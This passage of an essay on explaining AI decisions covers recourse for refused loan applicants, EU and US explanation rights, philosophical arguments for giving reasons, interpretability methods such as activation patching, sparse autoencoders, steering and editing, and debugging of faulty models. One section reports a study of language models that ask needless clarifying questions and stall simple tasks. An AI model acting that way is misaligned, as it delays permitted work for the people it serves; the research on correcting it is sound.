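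Refused applicants benefit from feeling better treated, even if they still don't get a loan. But people's ratings of explanations have proved a poor guide to how well they perform with them, so favourable reactions to recourse are weak evidence that it works. A direct test would give a random half of refused applicants a flipset (a list of changes that would get them approved) and the rest an ordinary notice, then record who applied again, who got a loan and who repaid it. The comparison group is necessary because some people would have found better jobs anyway. Repayment matters because counting only approvals would make gaming the model look like success, and applicants who get loans they can't repay may be worse off than before.

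### Grounds for contesting a decision

People need different information to contest a decision than to comply with it. An applicant can contest the facts the bank used, the rule it applied to those facts, or how it applied the rule.

The counterfactual about the missed payment is useless as advice, but it may be the best one for challenging the decision. Suppose the applicant never missed a payment and the bank has confused them with another customer. If they learn that they would have got the loan with a clean payment record, they know to check that record. Once the bank corrects it, they score 5.5 without changing anything themselves. The counterfactual about income gives them nothing to dispute if the bank has their income right.

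Counterfactuals can also expose an objectionable rule. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. For some black students, the counterfactuals included a change of race, which is evidence that race affected those predictions. A counterfactual without a change of race doesn't show that race had no effect, because each counterfactual describes only some of the ways a decision depends on the facts. Wachter and colleagues think large statistical comparisons are better at detecting systematic bias than explanations of single decisions, but individual applicants can't make such comparisons because they have only their own cases.

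### Rights to an explanation in law

The most important European ruling on these questions arose after an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. Dun & Bradstreet said it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally, and claimed that the rest was a trade secret.

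According to the judgment, the agency gave the customer a score that showed very good credit standing, although it had treated her as not creditworthy. The Austrian court saw clear signs that the information was false, and worried that the right would be worthless if people couldn't check what a company told them. An expert it appointed wanted the customer to receive her data, the formula, the value assigned to each factor, and a list of scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

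The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025, in case C-203/22. As the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment, explains:

- The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how.
- It may be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result.
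- Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because it is not a concise and intelligible explanation.
- If the company claims that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

The stated purpose is to let people understand and challenge the decision. Under the first point, the explanation must describe the procedure "actually" used, so a plausible account of a different procedure would fail the test. Counterfactual explanations fit the second point well, though the Court offered them as one suitable way to inform people and did not say that a single counterfactual is always enough. The last point helps with checking. An applicant may understand a summary but be unable to verify it, while an expert could verify the formula for them.

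Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* adds a right to an explanation from organisations that use AI systems the Act classes as high-risk. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision. The right applies to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Credit scoring is on the list of high-risk uses in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act. The right also applies when a human makes the final decision using the system's output (Agent Liability EU, *EU AI Act Article 86*), so a bank couldn't avoid it by having a loan officer approve the model's recommendations.

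Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but it is unclear whether that date still holds. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026, and Mondaq reports that it moved the application date for high-risk uses such as credit assessment to 2 December 2027. However, SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* states that the new dates concern the requirements in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. On that reading, the right has applied since August 2026. A lender could argue that Article 86 has nothing to apply to yet, because Article 6, which classes these systems as high-risk, is in the postponed part, so applicants can't be confident of having this right before December 2027.

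In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people who are refused credit to an adverse action notice giving the principal reasons. Congress wanted these notices to discourage discrimination, teach people about their credit standing and give them a chance to correct mistakes. Ustun and colleagues note that a notice may contain nothing the applicant can act on, and suggest including a flipset, a list of changes the applicant could make to reverse the model's decision.

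The official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Act, has long accepted two ways of choosing reasons from a credit score. A lender may choose the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants, or below the average of those who just passed. In the loan model, the first method gives income and the missed payment. If those who just pass typically have an income of 40, savings of 20 and one missed payment, the second gives income and savings. The commentary also says a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against someone. A bank might therefore cite "savings" as a reason, and nearly every applicant would assume they had saved too little.

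### Vredenburgh's argument for a right to explanation

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh gives a moral argument for such laws in *The Right to Explanation* (2022). She starts from people's interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent their interests and values to those who make decisions about them and to further those interests within an institution. She argues that this interest matters especially in hierarchical institutions that people can't realistically avoid, that opaque decisions seriously threaten it, and that people need explanations to protect it. Since she thinks institutions can provide explanations without too great a burden, she concludes that people have a right to them.

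She argues that institutions should explain the rules they follow, including how the rules produce decisions and what is supposed to justify them. Such an explanation goes further than a single counterfactual. An applicant who knew the rule for savings could have foreseen that a better-paid job might not be enough, and could have asked the bank why it penalises people for saving.

The burden of providing explanations is easier to dispute than people's interest in receiving them. A bank that publishes its rule for savings also shows people how to game it, and competitors may copy the model. Disclosing the details to a court or regulator instead makes copying less likely but gives applicants less to plan with. The argument also depends on explanations helping people advocate for themselves, which they may not do if applicants misread them or the bank chooses the most convenient one. Some philosophers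 and lawyers therefore prefer a justification that doesn't depend on what people can do with an explanation.

### Reasons owed out of respect

One view is that institutions owe people reasons because people can assess them, and that imposing a decision without reasons treats people as objects to be managed. *The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) finds this idea in legal practice, where supreme courts explain their rulings even though the losing side cannot appeal. The loser can still criticise the reasons in public, and by giving them the court has treated the loser as someone it must answer to.

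An experiment that found no practical benefit from explanations wouldn't refute this view, but the view does rule out some explanations. A bank that gives an applicant a false but soothing reason doesn't respect the applicant's judgement, even if the applicant is satisfied with it.

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues doubt that explanations of AI decisions can serve the purposes that giving reasons serves in law. They identify four of these purposes and test explanations against each.

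- **Better decisions.** Judges who know they must justify a ruling think harder about it. A model makes its prediction in the same way whether or not anyone will explain it afterwards.
- **Due process.** Reasons help people prepare a challenge. The usual methods give rough clues that laypeople struggle to interpret, and the company producing them may have interests opposed to theirs.
- **Human agency.** Reasons acknowledge that both the person deciding and the person decided about are autonomous. It is unclear whether a machine can acknowledge anyone.
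- **Authority.** Reasons make decisions easier to accept. Explanations of AI do this well, even when the decision is wrong.

They conclude that a right to explanation could sometimes do people more harm than good, because it would mainly help institutions win acceptance for their decisions. They admit they offer no alternative way to deal with the risks of AI.

The argument about better decisions dismisses the effect on the bank's staff too quickly. Having to explain a decision doesn't change how a model computes it, but it might make the staff more careful. If they had to tell applicants that savings above 20 had lowered their scores, they would have a reason to look into the rule before using it. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues allow that explanations may influence the people around a model, though they expect the effect to be small. One could test this by comparing the models that lenders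 build with and without a duty to explain them.

The doubt about agency also seems misplaced, because it is the bank that owes the reasons, not the model. People at the bank decided to use the model, set its threshold and chose its inputs, and they can answer for those choices. Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, gives an example that helps show what such an answer would cover. A company rejects Nora, a competent candidate, on an algorithm's recommendation. Nora could ask which of her features led to the rejection, as most methods address. She could also ask who was in the training data, why the company measured her by these features, and what the developers designed the algorithm to optimise. Different choices at any of these stages might have produced another recommendation. Kasirzadeh argues that Nora can't learn from a list of important features why anyone should trust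 the prediction.

The argument about due process is harder to answer because it concerns the quality of the explanations people get. The Court of Justice's ruling partly answers it by requiring an intelligible account of the procedure actually applied and allowing a court to examine what the company wants to keep secret. Whether ordinary applicants can use that account to win a challenge has not yet been tested.

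One objection to the respect view itself is that juries usually give no reasons, even when they send someone to prison. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues point out that the law restrains jurors in other ways, such as making them deliberate together. If a jury can convict someone without disrespecting them, giving reasons isn't the only way to treat a person as an agent. A defender of the respect view could reply that defendants hear the evidence and answer it in open court before the verdict. Most loan applicants get no such hearing, so the bank's reasons may be their first chance to learn what it holds against them.

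Respecting applicants also seems to require justifying the decision to them, and naming its cause may not do that. "Your savings were above 20" correctly identifies something that lowered the applicant's score, but doesn't explain why it should have. The bank's best answer may be that the model found the pattern in old loans. If the bank admits this, the applicant at least knows that nobody there can defend the rule, and can object on that ground.

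## Whether explaining a model's internals makes it possible to change its behaviour

A bank that can't defend its model's rule for savings could try to remove it. The philosopher James Woodward's account of explanation implies that developers could learn how to do this from a good explanation of the model. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), Woodward argued that explaining something means showing what it depends on, so that one can say what would have happened if things had been different. On this account, one variable causes another if some intervention on the first would change the second. The intervention must affect the second variable only through the first, and the relationship must hold over some range of changes, but not necessarily all.

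The invented loan model's formula is an explanation of this kind. Developers can tell from it that holding the savings term at 3 for everyone with savings above 20 would remove the penalty. This would raise the applicant's score from 3.5 to 4 and would not change the score of anyone with savings of 20 or less.

For Woodward, a cause can explain an effect even if nobody is able to intervene on it. The Moon's gravity explains the tides, for example, though nobody can move the Moon. Developers don't face this limit with neural networks, because they can overwrite any number inside them. If a true account of a network's mechanism still gives them no control, then either the account is missing something or it answers a different what-if question from the one they have.

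### How researchers explain what happens inside a network

Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, describe interpretability research as a cycle. Researchers break a network into components, form a hypothesis about what each component does, and test that by intervening on the network. If the hypothesis fails, they revise it or the components and start again.

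The basic test is activation patching. Researchers run a model on two inputs, copy an activation from the first run into the second, and see whether the output changes. The loan model's three terms can stand in for activations. The refused applicant has terms of 3, 2.5 and −2, which give a score of 3.5. Someone with an income of 60, savings of 10 and no missed payments has terms of 6, 1.5 and 0, and gets the loan with a score of 7.5. Copying that person's income term into the refused applicant's run raises the score to 6.5, and copying the missed-payments term instead raises it to 5.5. Either change reverses the refusal. Copying only the savings term lowers the score to 2.5.

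A circuit is a set of components that pass information to one another and together produce some behaviour. The best-known example in language models is the induction head. Suppose "Aunt Sally" appears in a text and "Aunt" appears again later. A component in one layer records, at each word, which word came before it. A component in a later layer uses this record to find the word that followed "Aunt" earlier and copies it, so the model predicts "Sally". Researchers can test this account by disabling either component.

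Single units are often poor components for such an account, because one unit may respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a network represents more concepts than it has units, and so spreads each concept over many of them. Sparse autoencoders are meant to undo this. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a list of activations as a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the standard form:

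$$z = \sigma(xW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = zW_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations, $z$ is the longer list and $\hat{x}$ is an attempt to rebuild $x$ from $z$. The entries of $z$ are called features (not to be confused with a model's input features). In the version they use, $\sigma$ sets any entry below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the others as they are. Training chooses the matrices $W$ and the constants $b$ to make

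$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_0$$

as small as possible on average, where $\lVert z \rVert_0$ counts the entries of $z$ that aren't zero and $\lambda$ sets the price of each one. Each row of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction in activation space that belongs to one feature.

To see what the penalty does, suppose a layer has only two units, with activations (1.2, 1.6), and the autoencoder has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activations equal 1.2 times the first direction plus 1.6 times the second, and they also equal 2 times the third. Both descriptions are exact, but the second uses one feature instead of two, so the penalty steers training towards it. Someone then has to work out what the third feature represents, usually by having a language model read the texts on which it is most active.

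### Steering and editing

To steer a network, developers add a multiple of some direction to its activations while it runs:

$$h' = h + \alpha w,$$

where $h$ is the original list of activations, $w$ is the direction and $\alpha$ is the strength. One can get $w$ by subtracting the average activations on texts without a concept from the average on texts with it, or by taking the direction of an autoencoder feature. Another source is a linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained to tell from the activations whether the concept is present.

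Developers can also clamp a feature of an autoencoder by fixing its entry in $z$ at a chosen value. In the two-unit example, clamping the third feature at 5 turns (1.2, 1.6) into (3, 4). Real autoencoders rebuild activations imperfectly, so Jørgensen and Hansen add back the original error $x - \hat{x}$ to keep what the autoencoder failed to capture.

Editing changes a model's parameters, so the effect persists without further intervention. ROME, an influential method for editing facts in language models, treats one matrix in one layer as a lookup table and alters it so that a subject, such as Paris, retrieves a different fact. Ordinary fine-tuning also changes parameters, by training the model further on examples of the desired behaviour, but it doesn't require anyone to know what the parameters do.

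### Finding a fact and changing it

ROME's developers used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to locate facts and so decide which layers to edit. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether locating the facts had helped.

Causal tracing starts with a prompt the model completes correctly, such as one asking which city the Space Needle is in. In one example the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 92%. The researchers add random noise to the model's representation of "Space Needle", and the probability falls to 0.1%. They then restore activations from the undamaged run, a few layers at a time, and measure

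$$\text{tracing effect} = p(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise, restored } v) - p(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise}),$$

where $v$ is the restored set of activations. A large effect suggests that these layers carry the fact.

Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a language model with 28 layers, and used ROME to replace each fact with a false one at several different layers. If facts are easiest to change where they are stored, edits should work better at layers with larger tracing effects. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

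Part of the reason is that ROME succeeds almost anywhere. Its average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for causal tracing to predict. The result therefore doesn't show that the traced locations are wrong. It does undermine the common practice of treating a successful edit as confirmation of where a fact is stored. A successful edit at layer 6 is no evidence that the fact is at layer 6 if the edit would have worked at layer 13 as well.

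Tracing also has a different goal from editing, since it looks for what would restore a true answer after the input is damaged, while editing tries to install a false one. Hase and colleagues tried several variants of the editing task and found the clearest relationship with tracing in one that, like tracing, started from a noisy input and aimed at the true answer. This roughly fits Woodward's account, in which an explanation supports the interventions it describes but may give no information about others. Even on that task, though, a developer would have done better to ignore the tracing results and always edit an early-to-middle layer.

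Some unlearning methods rely on the same assumption: they try to remove particular knowledge from a model by changing only the region thought to hold it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* that nobody had tested these methods thoroughly enough to know whether they remove that knowledge and leave the rest intact.

### Information that is present but not used

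If a model's activations contain the right answer but its output is wrong, it might be possible to correct the output by changing the activations. Basu, Patel and colleagues tried this with medical triage in *Interpretability without actionability* (2026). They gave two language models 400 short case descriptions, 144 of which involved a hazard that needed action, and asked for a recommendation. Steerling-8B, which passes its calculations through 33,732 named medical concepts, detected 51 of the hazards. Qwen 2.5 7B, a general-purpose model, detected 65.

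A linear probe on Qwen's activations did far better, with an AUROC of 0.982. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen hazard higher than a randomly chosen harmless case, so 0.5 is chance. Basu and colleagues then tried four ways of using this information to improve the answers.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: hazard-related concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
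| Steerling: random concepts set to zero (control) | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: 20 autoencoder features clamped | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: direction added at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: direction added at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The figures for Steerling cover only the cases that a physician wrote. Its best result came from switching hazard-related concepts off, the opposite of what one would expect from their labels, and random concepts did no worse. The corrections therefore seem to come from disturbing the model in general. The autoencoder had thousands of features that were significantly more or less active on hazards, but clamping the top 20 changed no answers.

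The last two rows look more encouraging. For both, the researchers took the difference between Qwen's average activations on detected and missed hazards and added it during the run. They call the first method activation patching and the second truthfulness separator vector steering, but both use the same formula on neighbouring layers. At a strength of 1, each method lost as many detected hazards as it corrected missed ones, and so did a random direction. At higher strengths, the methods produced a real gain but left about three quarters of the missed hazards uncorrected.

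Even this result may be too favourable, because Basu and colleagues computed the directions from the same hazards they tested them on, and their comparison doesn't count false alarms. A direction that made Qwen more likely to report a hazard in every case would correct many missed hazards and lose few detected ones, but it would also flag more of the 256 harmless cases as hazards.

Basu and colleagues conclude that a model can contain nearly perfect knowledge of a task without acting on it. The gap between knowledge and action is probably smaller than they first reported. They classified answers by searching for key phrases, and a better search raised Qwen's detection rate from 45% to 73%. The probe's score is also hard to interpret as knowledge. Physicians invented half the cases, including 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real messages from patients. A probe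 that only recognised invented cases would have caught 92% of the hazards and cleared 73% of the harmless cases. The probe's AUROC was also 0.96 at the first layer, before the model had done much processing, so the probe may be relying mostly on the words themselves.

I would therefore be cautious about saying that explanation failed to give control here, because by Woodward's standard the researchers had a correlation and not yet an explanation. The probe showed that one could extract the answer from the activations, but not why Qwen's output didn't depend on them.

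### When prompting works better

Steering also has alternatives that need no explanation of the model's internals. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared a dozen ways of making a language model work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers. The tests used 500 concepts at each of four places in two of Google's Gemma models. A second language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a 0 on any of them gives 0.

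They tested separately how well most of the methods could detect a concept in a text.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning (LoReFT, the best version) | not tested | 0.741 |
| ReFT-r1, trained both to detect and to steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
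| Autoencoder feature, chosen by how well it detects | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting won by a wide margin on the larger model and narrowly, if at all, on the smaller one. The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting a concept but among the worst for getting the model to produce it. Choosing autoencoder features by how well they detected the concept greatly improved detection but slightly worsened steering. So a direction that can be used to detect a concept is not necessarily one the model uses to write about it.

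Wu and colleagues blame the autoencoders' poor results partly on the feature labels, which were generated automatically and often described particular words instead of broader ideas. Jørgensen and Hansen followed this up by matching features to the tags that people attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They then discarded features that a separate measure predicted would steer badly, kept the 50 best matches, and set the strength for each feature individually. The features then performed nearly as well as LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, but still worse than prompting.

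So some of the failure in *AxBench* came from not identifying what the features did, and better explanations improved control. But Jørgensen and Hansen tested features that had survived their selection. A developer usually starts with a concept and needs a feature for it, and there may be no good one. They also suggest that prompting has an unfair advantage because developers train these models to follow instructions. That is a fair point about what the features represent, but it is no reason for a developer who only wants the behaviour to avoid prompting.

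### Changes that reached their target

The best recent evidence that internal explanations can give control comes from a very small setting. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, studied language models that ask needless questions. For example, a user says to ship the draft addressed to Sam, and the model asks which draft, even though only one is addressed to Sam. The researchers made pairs of cases with identical instructions, so that only the list of available items determined whether the request was ambiguous. They labelled the needless questions using a fixed rule, which they checked against human judgement.

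Researchers trained one probe to predict whether the model was about to ask a question and another to tell whether the request was ambiguous, then intervened on each. In all five model families, moving the activations along the first probe's direction at the moment of decision turned between 72% and 100% of needless questions into correct actions. They had chosen the layer and strength of the intervention in advance and tested it on cases held back from training. Moving the activations in random directions changed at most one case in 74.

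The second probe gave a different result. In four of the five families, the activations correctly encoded that the request was clear even when the model asked for clarification, and changing that information did not affect the decision. A developer who had found only this probe might have wasted effort trying to improve how the model recognises ambiguity. The intervention distinguished the information the model contained from the information its decision depended on, which Basu and colleagues' probe could not do.

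Zavattari and colleagues used both probes, steering the model only when one indicated that the request was clear and the other that the model was about to ask a question. In simulations, this removed most of the supervisor's work and kept the questions worth asking. Telling the model in its prompt not to ask needlessly made matters worse, so prompting doesn't always work better than steering.

Making the change permanent was harder. The researchers fine-tuned only the layers where steering had worked, and compared this with unrestricted fine-tuning on the same data. Restricted fine-tuning was reliably better in one model family and unrestricted fine-tuning was better in three. In the fifth, the restricted version passed on some runs and failed on others. The rule they had written down to predict which models would benefit failed, and they stopped after a revised rule failed too. They understood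 where each model made its decision well enough to steer it, but still couldn't tell whether an edit there would last.

The study also covers a narrow range of models, only five of thirteen candidate families, because it required models that sometimes asked when they didn't need to and sometimes acted. Its tasks are much simpler than the work people give such models.

People can also make a targeted change to a model without understanding the fault. In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) gave eight machine learning practitioners a tool for inspecting and steering CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In one task, words written on an object made the model misclassify it. In the other, changing the person in a picture from a man to a woman shifted the model's answer towards lower-status jobs. The tool listed autoencoder features by how much each seemed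 to contribute to the model's answer, and participants could scale each feature's activation from zero to twice its normal level.

All eight participants corrected both faults, including some who had not identified the fault or the feature responsible. They could try one feature after another, mostly by switching it off, until the model gave the right answer. Six said they trusted the results because they saw the model respond, not just because an explanation sounded plausible. Seeing the model respond is a better basis for trust, but it covers only the images they tried, and each task had only two. Participants worried that a correction might have side effects or fail on other images.

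### Why a successful change may not confirm the explanation

A successful intervention supports the explanation that predicted it, but how strongly depends on what other explanations predicted. In the two-unit example, adding the third direction, (0.6, 0.8), turns (1.2, 1.6) into (1.8, 2.4). This can be described as strengthening one concept that the network represents along that direction, or two concepts that it represents with one unit each. Both descriptions predict the same numbers and therefore the same output. The sparsity penalty favours the first description, but the autoencoder's designers chose that penalty, and the network need not conform to it.

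Adding (1, 0) alone might distinguish between these accounts, since it should change only one concept if the second person is right. But in a large network, researchers test only a small share of the possible interventions, so many accounts may still fit the results.

In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues studied networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation of certain kinds. They found several different circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, several interpretations of a single circuit, and several algorithms that matched the same network under intervention. The same year, Denis Sutter and colleagues examined tests that translate a network's activations into the variables of a proposed algorithm and check that interventions on the two agree. They proved that, under certain assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if there is no limit on how complicated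 the translation can be. In one experiment, they perfectly matched an algorithm to language models with random parameters, which couldn't do the task.

As with heat maps, researchers learn little about a trained network from a test that a random network also passes. Restricting the translation, for instance to simple directions, addresses this problem, but the conclusion then depends on assuming that the network represents things simply. Researchers have evidence for this assumption in many cases, but no guarantee that it holds.

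Whether an explanation must be the only one that fits the model's behaviour depends on its purpose. If two explanations predict the same results for every change a bank might make to its model, the bank's developers can use either. If conditions change and the predictions start to differ, past success no longer shows which explanation to use. A regulator who wants to know why a model treated people as it did also needs more than an explanation that has worked so far.

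Controls can rule out the weakest explanations. Basu and colleagues used random concepts as a control and found that their targeted ones had no special effect. In Zavattari and colleagues' study, random directions had almost no effect, so the result is hard to attribute to disturbance in general. Orgad and colleagues also recommend checking whether the chosen component accounts for the behaviour better than alternatives do, and whether intervening on it leaves unrelated behaviour unchanged. Labarta and colleagues' participants corrected answers for single pictures without either check, so their success supports little more than the claim that a feature affected those answers.

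### What researchers should aim for

These results have contributed to a dispute over the purpose of studying networks' internals. Orgad and colleagues want researchers to compare their methods with prompting and fine-tuning as well as with one another. They rate work by how precisely it specifies an action and how well it shows that the action helps, and they admit that many lines of research have no decisive evidence of an advantage over ordinary methods. They partly blame publishing, where a paper can succeed by introducing a new method without showing that it is useful. Another obstacle is that most of the methods need a model's parameters, which the companies with the most capable models usually keep private.

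Neel Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar position when they gave up trying to reverse-engineer models completely and turned to work tied to measurable tasks. A finding by Zavattari and colleagues supports the DeepMind team's preference for trying simple things first. Zavattari and colleagues had planned to study models that repeat a question the user has already answered, but the fault disappeared once the surrounding program showed the model its own previous question, so the model itself didn't need repair.

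Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the ambitious goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argues that a full account of a mechanism lets researchers distinguish between hypotheses that predict the same outward behaviour, much as a debugger lets a programmer see what a program is doing without guessing from its output. He also thinks researchers can measure progress by checking whether their circuits are becoming simpler while still accounting for the behaviour. The problem of competing accounts is a reason to want more complete explanations, since fewer rivals could match them, but it is also a reason to doubt that researchers would recognise the right one.

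Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott reject this approach in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They compare neural networks to other complex systems, such as the weather, whose behaviour people can't usefully reduce to a few simple parts, and they doubt that anyone could compress a huge model into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They recommend working from the top down, by finding patterns across many units that correspond to traits such as honesty and using those patterns to control the model.

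Judged by the same test, their alternative has a mixed record so far. Linear artificial tomography, a method from that research programme, scored 0.127 for steering in *AxBench*, below the autoencoders. The concepts in *AxBench* were mostly narrower than honesty, so this is not a fair test of the whole approach, but it gives no reason to think that working from the top down makes control easy. The argument about compression is a stronger objection to explaining a whole network than to explaining one behaviour. Zavattari and colleagues stopped most needless questions with a single direction, which they found without explaining the rest of the model.

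In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat the pragmatic and ambitious programmes as two of six orientations with different goals. They list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks. Evidence on whether more complete explanations give more control would help decide between the programmes. Researchers could explain one behaviour at several levels of detail and have separate teams use each explanation to change it, while another team used only prompts and fine-tuning. The researchers would then need to test the changed models on new inputs and check what else had changed. If the teams with the fullest explanation did no better, Gao's case would have to rest on what explanations reveal about a model rather than on how well they help people change it.

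## Whether explanations help developers find a model's faults

An explanation may help developers find a fault by showing that the model uses something it shouldn't. They can then confirm the fault with a test, and change the training data, the model or the way people use it. In the invented loan model, a developer who plotted the savings term would see the penalty for savings above 20, and could confirm it by changing only an applicant's savings. The bank could then remove the penalty, look for its source in the old loan records, or stop using the model for people with large savings.

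Only the first step needs an explanation. A developer who already suspected the savings term could have run the test without one. Explanations are therefore most useful to developers when they reveal faults nobody had thought to test for.

### The pneumonia model

The standard example of an explanation revealing a fault is the model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) traces the problem to a mid-1990s project whose researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks made the best predictions, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers also tried a less accurate system that learned readable rules, one of which was that a history of asthma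 lowers the risk of death.

Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but hospitals had usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which kept their death rate low. Hospitals could have sent these patients home if they had decided whom to admit using a model with the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death.

The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but decided against using the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed correcting. For example, if pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned to keep them out of hospital too. They chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the researchers could correct this by changing one weight.

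Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, and trained a more flexible interpretable model:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i,j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j).$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability of death, $\beta_0$ is a constant, and each $f_j$ is a curve that the model learns for one feature. The last sum covers ten selected pairs of features. Because the model adds its terms together, a doctor can inspect each one separately. Each point added to the total multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least a point, which would raise a 10% risk to at least 23%. The invented loan model has the same form, without the pairs.

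The model's AUROC was 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression (0.843) and random forests (0.846), so interpretability did not reduce accuracy here. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, but a developer could delete that term or redraw it by hand. The curves also revealed problems that developers had missed in the original project. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, perhaps because these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. The heart-rate curve was based on no data between 40 and 120 beats per minute, because the dataset recorded normal rates as zero.

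Ordinary accuracy testing would not have exposed the asthma problem, and deleting the asthma term would probably have lowered the model's measured accuracy. A doctor could have found the problem without an explanation by checking how the model scored each condition known to be dangerous. Checking how it handled missing heart rates would have been much harder to think of.

The explanation was useful only because someone knew that asthma is dangerous. Caruana and colleagues also warn against reading the curves as causal effects, since adding or removing a feature and retraining would change the curves of correlated features. For the same reason, if a developer tried to repair the model by removing asthma from the inputs and retraining, the model might learn some of the same pattern from wheezing.

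Whether the pattern is a fault depends on what the model is for. In a later talk, Caruana (2022) pointed out that the original model suits health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know how patients fare under the care they usually get, and patients with asthma do fare better under that care.

### Suspected and unsuspected cues

Developers of opaque models have to rely on post hoc explanations to find faults. They often look for spurious cues, which are features that predict the right answer in the training data but have no meaningful connection with the task. In 2019, for example, Marcus Badgeley and colleagues showed that a network trained to detect hip fractures relied on which scanner had taken the image.

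In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted a background cue in a set of photos by pasting every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. They then trained a network to tell birds from dogs. The network classified 97% of empty backgrounds as the animal paired with them in training, and heat maps from most of the attribution methods tested correctly highlighted the background.

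People made only partial use of this information. In a related study, 54 participants played quality testers for a company selling a classifier of dog breeds, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend it. With two of the three attribution methods, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for one that relied on the background. With the third, it was 3 for both models. Most participants noticed that the heat maps highlighted the wrong part of the picture, but some recommended the faulty model anyway. They rejected a model trained on wrong labels more firmly, mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong.

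The background in that study was clearly visible. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when developers don't know which cue to look for. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photos of dogs, adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to images of one class in each set. They counted a network as defective if adding the cue to other images switched more than 85% of them to that class, and as sound if each cue switched fewer than 10%.

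Heat maps of tagged images highlighted the tag when the network was defective. On the hand X-rays, the plain gradient's maps had a similarity of 0.65 to an ideal map showing only the tag, on a scale where unrelated images score close to 0 and identical ones score 1. But the maps scored 0.56 even for a sound network, which ignored the tag. A developer who saw the tag highlighted might therefore have looked for a fault that didn't exist. The methods were poor at revealing reliance on a blurred background.

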